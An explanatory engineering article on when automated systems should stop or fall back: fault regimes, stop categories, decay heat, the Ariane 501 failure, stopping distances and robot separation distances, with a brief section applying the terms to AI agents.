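# When autonomous systems should halt: stopping criteria and fail-safe design

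## Stopping, falling back and the safe state

An automated system that encounters a fault, a blocked path or a situation it cannot judge can stop or switch to another way of operating. Engineers make most of this choice when they design the system. Builders of factory machinery and aircraft have worked on it for decades, designers of automated cars took it up more recently, and developers of AI agents now face a version of it. The choice primarily affects safety, but it also affects controllability. Engineers use that word for how well actuators can influence a process, how well a person present can cope with a malfunction, and how far people can intervene in a system.

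The safe response to losing a sensor can differ greatly between systems. A mechanical power press drives a slide down onto a die to cut or shape metal, and some presses have a presence sensor that stops the slide when a hand enters the danger area. *Mechanical power presses*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires that a failure of this sensor not prevent the press from stopping normally when it needs to. The failure must prevent the next stroke until someone corrects it, and the system must indicate the failure. The factory loses some production while the press is idle, but nobody is hurt.

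On 18 July 2018 an Airbus A330 began its take-off from Brisbane for Kuala Lumpur with covers still on all three pitot probes, the sensors that measure airspeed. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, the aircraft's systems detected invalid airspeed at 50 knots and the main displays showed a red flag in place of the reading. The pilots did not respond until the aircraft was too fast to abandon the take-off safely, so they continued. They climbed to 11,000 feet, circled while they worked through their procedures, and landed back at Brisbane about an hour after starting the take-off. No injuries were reported among the 229 people on board.

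An aircraft in the air has no safe state equivalent to a press at rest. In this take-off, the same fault called for stopping at first and for continued flight a little later. The ATSB concluded that a quicker reaction would have let the crew reject the take-off at low speed.

### Fault, failure and safe state

"Fault" and "failure" have different technical meanings, though everyday speech treats them as the same. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour once a fault takes effect. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) takes both definitions from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues)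 places an error between the two, and defines it as the part of a system's total state that may lead to a failure. On the A330, the covers were the fault, the wrong values inside the air data systems were the error, and the missing airspeed on the displays was the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because a correct value overwrites the wrong one or a redundant part masks it.

The chain also runs upwards because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. If the presence sensor on a press stops working, the sensor has failed, but the press so far only has a fault, and whether and how it will fail is still open. Designers can therefore interrupt the chain at any level.

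An autonomous system stops or falls back to reach a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues define as a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. The definition implies a risk threshold, so a safe state can still involve some danger. The system also doesn't have to be at a standstill. ISO 26262 uses the term only for an operating mode after a failure, but the broader definition also covers a fault-free machine at work, such as an airliner in normal cruise.

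Whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A car that pulls over after a fault forces other drivers to adapt, and whether that is acceptable depends on the road. The minimal risk condition, the stable stopped condition an automated vehicle reaches when it cannot finish its trip, is therefore not necessarily a safe state.

A stopping criterion is the rule that sets the condition under which a system ends its activity. The press has two such rules, one for a hand in the sensing field during the downstroke and one for a failed sensor. The rule for the A330 also depends on timing, since Airbus recommends that pilots reject a take-off for unreliable airspeed only if they identify the problem early enough to stop safely. The ATSB found this rule incomplete because pilots had no clear guidance on whether to reject a take-off if a single airspeed display failed below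 some nominal speed. In a separate notice, *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off*, the bureau urged manufacturers and operators to work out which response is safest in each phase of the take-off.

A fallback is a second way to continue the task, or to reach a safe state, when the first way fails. The A330 had one called the back-up speed scale, a display that shows pilots the limits of safe flight instead of an airspeed.

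### Four outcomes of a fault

With these terms in hand, Stolte and colleagues sort what a system does after a fault into regimes. They start from the set F of all distinct faults that can occur in the system. Any subset f of F is a fault combination, which may hold one fault, several at once, or none. For each combination they define the system's operability, o(f):

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified functionality;
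- o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state and does not provide it;
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

Functionality means what the system does as it interacts with its surroundings. Performance means how much of that functionality it delivers, how well and how promptly. Nominal performance is the level expected of the system without faults, and available performance is the level that remains under the combination f. Comparing these two levels splits the case o(f) = 1 into subcases.

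| Regime | o(f) | Available performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational (no fault) | 1 | At least nominal | A healthy press at work |
| Fail-operational | 1 | At least nominal | Steering in which a second motor can supply all the torque required |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Below nominal | An engine's limp-home mode, which lets a trip continue at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Not applicable | A press that will not start another stroke |
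| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Not applicable | A moving car that cannot steer |

A fail-safe system in this sense stops performing its function and goes to a well-defined condition in which it stays safe. A fail-degraded system keeps working safely, but with reduced performance. A car that drives so slowly on a motorway that it endangers the traffic behind it is therefore fail-unsafe rather than fail-degraded.

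Which label applies depends on the function in the specification. If the A330's specified function was controlled flight, and flying on the back-up scale posed no unreasonable risk, the aircraft was fail-degraded. If the function was to carry passengers to Kuala Lumpur that night, the aircraft stopped performing it and returned to the ground, which looks much more like fail-safe. Both readings are valid, so a claim about the regime is incomplete unless it also states the function.

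### Why the regime belongs to the fault combination

Stolte and colleagues argue that a regime such as "fail-operational" describes the response to a particular combination of faults, so the same system can be fail-operational for one combination and fail-unsafe for another. They therefore object to the common practice of calling a whole product "fail-operational", since that label would have to hold for every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each additional fault, so 20 distinct faults (an illustrative figure) produce a little over a million.

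Car engineers usually keep the task manageable by assuming one fault at a time, so the claim doesn't cover combinations of faults. How much this excludes depends on what counts as one fault. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on aircraft systems from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, treats multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent of each other. The Brisbane covers were meant to keep out local mud wasps. A wasp generally blocks one probe, but covers left in place block all three. Counting each blocked probe separately gives three faults, which a one-fault assumption would exclude, but under the FAA's definition the loss of all three would arguably count as one failure. The FAA asks designers to assume that any single failure will happen during a flight, however improbable, and to make sure that it is not catastrophic.

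Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not break down into countable faults, and that when they published, nobody had yet validated the definitions in the series development of a safety-critical product. The regimes also assume that the specification is sufficient and that the designers have fully considered the limits of their technology. They therefore barely cover a fault-free machine that meets a situation its designers never thought of, although the definition of the safe state does include that case.

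### A stopped part inside a working whole

The taxonomy's most useful feature is that it applies at every level of a system, and the steer-by-wire example of Stolte and colleagues shows the consequences. In a steer-by-wire car, no mechanical linkage carries the driver's effort to the wheels. An electronic control unit compares the desired steering angle with the actual one, calculates the torque needed, and divides it between two electric motors, A and B, which push the same steering rack. Stolte and colleagues treat the control unit as fail-operational and consider only the motors.

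Motor A now develops a fault, and a protective mechanism makes it torque-free. It no longer steers, and it stays in a defined condition, so for this fault motor A is fail-safe, with o = 0. What the steering as a whole does depends on motor B. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the car requires up to 10 newton metres of torque in either direction. If motor B alone can supply 10, the steering still meets its nominal performance and is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only 6, the steering works below nominal performance. It is then fail-degraded, provided that 6 newton metres are enough to operate the vehicle safely, perhaps at lower speed. If they are not, the steering is fail-unsafe for this fault. (Two healthy motors of 10 newton metres each would offer 20 against a requirement of 10, so nominal performance is not the same as the most a system can do.)

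The system can continue because motor A stops and goes limp, so it no longer opposes motor B on the rack. Had the faulty motor kept pushing in the wrong direction with 6 newton metres, only 4 of motor B's 10 would have been left to move the rack. In general, a stop at one level can let the level above continue, so asking whether a system "stops or carries on" makes little sense without specifying the level.

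If a second fault makes motor B torque-free too, the moving car cannot steer, even though each motor has done what its designers intended. Zero torque was a safe state for motor A only while motor B worked.

The A330 crew used the same arrangement between levels. Following their procedures, they shut down the air data systems, which were producing worthless airspeeds. This activated the back-up speed scale, which the ATSB judged highly effective in reducing the pilots' workload. The shutdown also made the normal extension of the landing gear unavailable, so the crew lowered the gear by gravity. Its main doors then stayed open and suffered slight damage on landing.

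A fallback can also lead to a stop. Stolte and colleagues describe an automated car with an emergency function called Safe Halt. While the normal driving function works, it keeps preparing an emergency path with a speed limit for each point. If it fails so badly that it can no longer keep the car safe (o = −1), Safe Halt follows the prepared path, checks it for obstacles with its own perception system, and brings the car to rest. The driving system as a whole is then fail-safe (o = 0), even though the normal driving function was fail-unsafe. This requires the selector that switches between the two functions to be fail-operational.

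### Rival usages

These terms have no settled meaning across engineering. Stolte and colleagues surveyed publications on cars and found that some writers call a system fail-operational if it keeps full functionality despite a fault, while others require only that a core function survive long enough to reach a defined state. They found no definitions of the regimes in the main automotive safety standards, and only one technical report on automated driving that defined them. The survey predates ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), which gives guidance on designing and testing automated vehicles.

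The meaning of "fail-safe" varies most. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, whether or not it stops. The FAA counts redundancy as a fail-safe design technique, citing second engines and second hydraulic systems that keep a function going after a failure. An aviation engineer would therefore attribute an airliner's ability to keep flying on one engine to fail-safe design, while Stolte's group would call the airliner fail-degraded or fail-operational.

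Computer scientists also have names for particular ways a system can stop working. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop (or fail-halt) if it fails only by halting. It is fail-passive if its output freezes at a constant value, and fail-silent if it delivers no output. Fail-fast software reports a likely failure as soon as it detects one, usually stops, and leaves the next level up to deal with the problem. These terms describe what other parts of the system will observe after a failure, or how soon, but not whether the result is safe. Stolte and colleagues leave fail-silent out of their scheme, partly because true silence is hard to imagine, since other parts can treat it as a signal when a part that normally transmits constantly goes quiet.

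From here on, fail-safe, fail-degraded, fail-operational and fail-unsafe carry the meanings in the table above.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web search or a program that edits files, and reading their results. The harness is the ordinary software around the agent that runs its tool calls and can end its run. Agents also have levels of failure. A failed tool call is a fault in the run, which can continue if the model tries again or picks another tool, or end if the model stops trying or the harness cuts it off. The terms for regimes are harder to apply to an agent than to a steering rack, because they require a sufficient specification of what the system should do, and an agent may have only a few sentences of instruction.

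## What a stop does, and systems with no safe way to stop

A fail-safe machine must reach its safe state even when a fault cuts off its power or control signal. Engineers usually design the machine to need power to keep running, so that losing power stops it. The process industries, which run refineries and chemical plants, call an automatic shutdown a "trip" and call this design "de-energise-to-trip".

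### Stopping by losing power

The train air brake descends from a design George Westinghouse patented in 1869. In its simplest version, the driver sends compressed air along the train to apply the brakes, so a burst hose leaves the train without brakes. On modern trains, air at full pressure instead fills a reservoir on each car and holds the brakes off. When the pressure falls, because the driver has released air or a coupling has parted, each car applies its brakes with the air in its own reservoir.

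Some valves use air pressure to stay in their normal position and a spring to move to the safe position when the air is cut, as described by Kenexis, a process safety consultancy. A deliberate command, a severed air line or a failed compressor will each make the valve move to its safe position. The designer has to decide which position is safe, since a fuel valve should normally spring shut and a cooling-water valve should spring open.

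According to Foord and Howard (2007), in *Energise or De-Energise to Trip?*, the principle of de-energising to trip is long established because of the danger of common-cause failures. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a power cut, disables several redundant channels together. A blackout disables every safety function that needs electricity to act, but it triggers those designed to act when power is lost. The drawback of de-energising to trip is false stops, because a loose wire also halts production. Foord and Howard also point out that back-up power supplies and diagnostics are very different from those of the last century, which gives designers some reason to reconsider the choice.

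De-energise-to-trip does not cover every fault. A valve can stick, and a stray voltage can keep a machine running. Many machine guards hold a signal at 24 volts while the guarded area is clear and drop it to zero to stop the machine. If the signal wire touches another 24-volt wire, the machine may keep running with a person inside. Manufacturers therefore use two signal wires and briefly interrupt the signal on each at different moments. If an interruption does not reach the other end, the device detects the short circuit.

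Some safe actions also need energy. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* lists draining a vessel and injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that slows a reaction, among the actions that may bring a plant to a safe state. It recommends deciding which action is required before choosing the power arrangement. *Electrical power systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says that large chemical processes should fail to a safe state when they lose electricity, but that safety may require keeping the electricity on in certain circumstances.

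### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

A machine with heavy moving parts does not come to rest the moment its power goes. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the power of the actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement. Descriptions from Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, and from the drive manufacturer Lenze in *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* give the following sequences:

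- Category 0: the control system cuts power to the actuators at once. The machine coasts to rest, or mechanical brakes stop it.
- Category 1: the control system keeps the power on and uses the motors to slow the machine down. It cuts the power once the machine stands still.
- Category 2: the control system slows the machine in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards. The motors keep their control functions, and the drive monitors their position.

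The standard calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop. Once the stop begins, the actuators can no longer control the process. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* explains that the motion then continues until friction overcomes inertia.

In an illustrative example, a spindle turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Friction alone slows it by 50 rpm each second, so it takes 60 seconds to come to rest after a category 0 stop. The motor can slow it by 1,000 rpm each second, so a category 1 stop takes 3 seconds. Someone who opens the guard 10 seconds into a category 0 stop finds the spindle still turning at 2,500 rpm, whereas a category 1 stop would already have brought it to rest.

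A category 1 stop is safer for machines with high inertia, as long as the drive and its controls work. It is also safer where an unplanned movement could hit something. According to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, an arm in a category 1 stop continues along its programmed path until it stands still. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave the path.

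The company nevertheless uses a category 0 stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A controlled stop relies on the controller, so it loses its advantage when the controller is faulty. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* does not class the controlled deceleration in a category 1 stop as safety-relevant. Designers commonly back up the deceleration with a timer that cuts the power after a set delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

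Category 2 suits machines that would move or drop something if they lost power, such as a motor holding up a load or a gripper holding a workpiece. It also allows a quick restart from a known position. But a motor that still has power can move on a faulty command, so category 2 is a poor choice when someone is about to reach into the machine, and emergency stops must use category 0 or 1. According to Automation World, the US machinery standard NFPA 79 allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision added category 1.

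A machine can have stops of all three categories, depending on its risk assessment. When stop commands conflict, category 0 takes priority, according to the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*.

### Decay heat after a reactor shutdown

A nuclear reactor can shut down exactly as designed and still be destroyed by decay heat. The protection system inserts control rods, which absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. But the fragments of the atoms that have already split remain radioactive, and no control system can stop their decay from heating the fuel.

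After a long and steady run, decay heat amounts to about 6.5% of the reactor's previous power at the moment of shutdown, about 1.5% after an hour and about 0.4% after a day. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reproduces a US Department of Energy handbook, gives the rounder and higher figures of 7%, 2% and 1%. The share depends on how long the reactor ran and at what power. An approximation that Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published in 1948 makes this explicit:

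P(t) / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, T is how long the reactor had run and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. The formula holds from about 10 seconds to 100 days after shutdown. For a reactor that has run for a year, it gives 1.1% of P₀ after an hour, 0.5% after a day and 0.25% after a week. Because the exponent is small, the heat only roughly halves between one hour and one day, even though the time since shutdown grows 24-fold.

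A reactor that produced 1,000 megawatts of heat before shutdown still produces about 15 megawatts (1.5%) an hour later, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water every hour. Something must keep removing that heat, and in many designs this takes pumps, which need electricity.

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 triggered the shutdown of the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, records that all control rods were inserted automatically. The earthquake had cut the supply from the grid, but the emergency diesel generators started and the emergency system kept cooling the reactors. The tsunami then flooded the generators and the seawater pumps used for cooling.

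*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a report by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, assesses the outcome against three safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat, and confining radioactive material. The plant controlled the reaction in all six units. It lost heat removal along with most of its electrical power, and the fuel in Units 1 to 3 melted. Confinement also failed, partly because the operators needed power to vent the containment vessels easily. The pools storing used fuel, removed from the reactors long before, lost their cooling too. On 16 December, nine months after the control rods went in, Japan's government announced a "cold shutdown state", a term it had to define specially for this plant.

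The shutdown stopped the chain reaction, but the plant had no safe state without cooling. Because the fuel keeps producing decay heat after a shutdown, a reactor needs fully reliable cooling for days or longer.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright because its controller must keep correcting its balance, whereas an ordinary industrial arm is bolted to the floor and its brakes can hold it still without electricity. If a category 0 stop locks the two-legged robot's joints, the robot can topple, and if the joints go limp, it collapses.

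The fall is also quick. If a rigid post has its mass concentrated 0.9 metres above the ground (an illustrative height), a small tilt grows exponentially, with a time constant of √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.3 seconds. Starting at rest and one degree off vertical, the post passes 30 degrees in a little over a second, so anyone standing next to it has little time to react.

In July 2026, Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reported that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the paper that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". The manufacturers said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots, but humanoids were only starting to enter workplaces. Agility, one of the manufacturers, had its robots working inside a Plexiglas cage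 at a car-parts factory, so a falling robot would not have landed on a worker.

The German company Neura Robotics has tried to build a better stop into its 176-pound (80-kilogram) model, 4NE1. The company's founder, David Reger, says the robot responds to a problem such as an unresponsive knee by trying to recover its balance, and collapses onto itself if that fails. The recovery attempt is a fallback, and the collapse is a stop that puts a smaller area of floor at risk than toppling over would. It resembles a category 1 stop because the robot needs power and control to get down in an orderly way. If the robot suddenly lost all power, only its mechanical design could affect how it fell.

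No published ISO safety standard yet covers industrial robots that must actively balance. According to the proposal for a new standard, ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, its standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of mobility, and its standard for service robots does not address industrial settings. The new document, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". This definition includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, because the hazard comes from loss of balance, whatever the robot's shape.

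By June 2026 ISO had a committee draft of the standard and had begun consulting its committee members. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade body A3, gave the timetable in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They aim to publish around May 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not settle how a robot should stop in a home. ISO will separately develop a second part on how companies install these robots in particular applications.

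A different international standard for legged robots has already appeared. It sets tests of how well these robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), a Russian news report from September. A robot that does well on these tests may fall less often, but the tests measure performance, so someone still has to specify what the robot does when its power fails.

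### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to a part that stopped itself, as its specification required.

Ariane 5's inertial reference system was a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer that calculated the rocket's orientation and velocity. It sent these to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two such units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a standby that the main computer could switch to if the active one failed.

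The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. It included a function that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for some 40 seconds into the flight, so that the team would not have to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 4 had used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the function, but the project left it in so that the two rockets would have common software.

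The function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit. The software had no protection on this conversion, so the computer raised an exception, the signal that an operation cannot finish normally.

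The developers had looked for this kind of error, identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about horizontal bias. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data, which nobody ran, would have exposed the fault.

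The rocket was lost because of both the exception and the response the specification required. After any exception, the unit had to report the failure on the data link, store the details in memory, and shut down the processor. The standby unit did so 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence. The active unit hit the same error about 0.05 seconds later and also shut down, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

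The active unit also put a diagnostic pattern on the data link. The main computer read it as flight data and commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not happened. The nozzles swung to their extreme positions, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed. The debris fell over about 12 square kilometres, most of it mangrove swamp or savanna.

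The Inquiry Board judged that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". It traced that decision to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a broken unit makes sense for those failures, because its twin is almost certainly healthy. But a software error affects identical units together. In this case, both units were still working when the rule shut them down over a number the flight no longer needed. They could not recover, because the orientation is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown in flight.

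Shutting down a part is safe only if the rest of the system is safe without it, which the shutdown rule does not ensure. A factory press is safe when its presence sensor goes silent, and a steer-by-wire motor can shut down safely if the other motor can steer the car safely alone. A rocket in the atmosphere needs to know its orientation at every moment, so it can tolerate losing one inertial unit only if another is still supplying data. The designers had assumed that another always would be. The failed unit also sent diagnostic output instead of going silent, and the main computer could not tell this output from a measurement.

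The Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to "stop sending best effort data". This would probably have helped Flight 501, whose sensors were sound, but it is too broad as a general rule. The A330 crew at Brisbane were better off after shutting down the air data systems, whose airspeeds were worthless. Continuing to send data helps when the data still carry information and the receiver has some indication of how reliable they are. Otherwise the data can do as much damage as the diagnostic pattern did.

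### Four questions about a proposed stop

Before relying on a stop, an engineer checks what energy will remain after it. Cutting the energy supply can leave a flywheel spinning, a load raised, a tank under pressure and nuclear fuel hot. Schneider Electric warns operators to keep out of a machine's working area while it coasts down. A trapped-key interlock can partly enforce this by holding the key to the access gate in the power switch until someone turns the power off. For the coasting spindle above, a designer would also have to delay the key's release for at least a minute. The remaining energy can also keep a system safe, as when air pressure holds a train's brakes on. That air can leak away, so a parked train also needs mechanical brakes.

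Designers next need to establish what must keep running after a stop. This often includes instruments as well as cooling or balance. At Fukushima the operators lost the readings they needed to judge the state of the reactors, and the IAEA concluded that essential instruments have to remain operable in accidents beyond those the designers planned for. Everything that must keep running needs a power supply that survives the event that caused the stop.

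A stop that protects the operator may endanger someone else, as when a train on fire halts in a tunnel and leaves its passengers far from an exit. The stopped position can also be dangerous. If a robot arm has pressed a person against a fixture, locking its brakes keeps the person trapped, so rescuers need a way to move the arm without power.

Finally, the engineer has to plan how the system leaves the stopped state. Under Kollmorgen's rules for machine stops, a stop overrides any start command, and resetting it must not create a hazard. For a machine tool, that can mean checking that nobody is inside before power returns. People may have to lift a humanoid robot off the floor. After a reactor shuts down, xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons strongly, builds up and can prevent a restart for many hours. The operator can then lose much of a day's production even if the stop was false.

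## How late a stop can begin

A moving machine travels some distance while stopping, and whatever it might hit may also move closer. The stop therefore has to begin while enough distance and time remain. Engineers calculate the latest safe moment from the machine's speed, how quickly it reacts and how hard it can brake.

### Stopping distance

A vehicle moving at speed v keeps that speed during its reaction time t, which runs from the appearance of a hazard until the brakes take hold. It covers v·t metres in this phase. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it needs v/a seconds to come to rest at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. The total stopping distance is

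d = v·t + v²/(2a)

For example, a car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) might react in 0.5 seconds and brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road. It would travel 10 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking, so it would need 35 metres to stop. At twice the speed it would need 120 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Even a short delay can cause a collision. Suppose an obstacle appears 35 metres ahead and the brakes take hold 0.45 seconds late. By then the car has travelled 9 of the 25 metres it needs for braking, and it hits the obstacle at 12 m/s (43 km/h).

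The formula also yields a speed limit. Solved for v, with D as the distance the car can see ahead, it becomes

v = a·(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

If fog or a bend cuts the view to 20 metres, the same car can stop for a stationary obstacle only if it drives at 14.3 m/s (52 km/h) or less. Oncoming traffic would require a lower speed, since it covers part of the same 20 metres.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

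When the hazard comes from a fault inside the machine, time is usually easier to count than distance. ISO 26262 uses the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from the occurrence of a fault to the hazardous event that the fault can cause. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the concept for other kinds of system, takes the shortest such time if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state before the interval ends. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the rule as

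detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose that a steering motor pushing the wrong way endangers a car after 100 milliseconds (all numbers here are illustrative). A monitor checks the motor's torque every 10 milliseconds and acts after three bad readings in a row, so detection takes up to 30 milliseconds. A switch then takes 20 milliseconds to cut the motor off, for a total of at most 50 milliseconds. The monitor could wait for up to seven bad readings, but eight would bring the total to 100 milliseconds. Waiting for more readings makes false stops rarer, but the time before the car is in danger limits how many the monitor can take before it acts.

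The car's wiring also uses up part of the interval. If a function is spread over many control units, each one adds delay. Moving the function to one central computer saves time, but that computer then becomes a single point of failure.

The time available to begin a stop can be zero. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015) analyses an actuator for which any erroneous current, however brief, counts as dangerous. A mechanism that detects the current and then cuts it off would always act too late, so the circuit must prevent any single failure from feeding the actuator.

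Switching to a backup has to meet the same deadline as stopping, so it gives a designer no extra time to detect the fault. In a fail-operational driving system, some logic must identify the healthy channel and hand over to it. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires the whole switch-over to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval.

### Keeping a robot arm away from people

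Near a robot arm, the person and the machine may both be moving. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO (2016) published for robots that share a workspace with people, sets a protective separation distance between the two. If a person comes closer than this, the robot may no longer be able to stop before contact. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula as

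S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In the table's example, the person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
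| S_s | Distance the robot covers while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

The factor ½ applies when braking is constant, as in the simplified version in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*. If the system does not measure how fast people move, the specification requires it to use 1.6 m/s as the person's speed.

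More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's walking, which the robot can reduce only by stopping sooner. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at the same rate, it needs half the braking time, and the distance falls to 0.79 metres. A controller can therefore slow the arm as a person approaches, instead of stopping it at a fixed line. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest permissible speed at a distance d:

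v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(d − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a the robot's braking rate, T_r its reaction time, and C the clearance that must remain after the stop. With the numbers from the table and a clearance of 0.3 metres to cover intrusion and uncertainty, the formula gives a maximum robot speed of 1.0 m/s at 1.19 metres, about 0.5 m/s at 0.8 metres, and zero at 0.46 metres.

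The calculated distance is only as accurate as the stopping time and stopping distance used to calculate it. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a Universal Robots arm, before allowing for intrusion and uncertainty about the person's position, using a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 250 millimetres, so these three values cannot all describe the same stop. Using 250 millimetres would increase the calculated distance by about 0.2 metres.

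Software delays also affect how late a stop can begin. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that safety standards call for worst-case execution times, so the calculation can't use the average speed of a neural network that detects people.

Humanoid robots are a harder case still, because their stopping time depends on how they balance and where they are in a step. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a related formula for placing a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who enters an area. The curtain must be at least 1.6 metres from the hazard for every second of stopping time, plus an allowance for intrusion. If the longest measured stop takes 1 second and the curtain detects objects 30 millimetres wide (illustrative figures), the distance is 1.73 metres. A 2-second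 stop increases it to 3.33 metres. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain, so the engineers restricted its route and speed. They describe the resulting distance as a measurement-based bound and do not claim that it is certified.

The separation formula has recently moved to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of the revised robot standard ISO 10218. This part incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, and Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the formulas are now in its Annex L. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard must follow it. ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, as published but plans to replace it. Judging by its title, the successor listed in *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, will cover physical contact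 and how much of it the human body can tolerate.

### States from which a stop is still possible

The distance and time limits above all mark the edge of the set of states from which a system can still stop safely. For the car, a state consists of its speed v and the free distance D ahead, and it is in the set if D is at least v·t + v²/(2a). At 20 m/s with 30 metres free, the illustrative car has not hit anything yet, but it has already left the set and braking can no longer prevent the collision.

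More generally, a state belongs to the set if at least one manoeuvre leads from it to a safe state, whatever the surroundings do within assumed limits. The manoeuvre does not have to be a plain stop. Above a certain speed, the A330 at Brisbane could reach a safe state only by taking off first.

A system can decide when to stop by taking its next step only if a verified stopping manoeuvre exists from the state that step leads to. If it starts with such a manoeuvre and always follows this rule, it always has a safe option, because it can either find a new step with a stop after it or carry out the stop it already has. The Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simpler trusted one, decides when to switch between them using a set of states similar to those from which a verified stop exists.

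### Fail-safe trajectory planning

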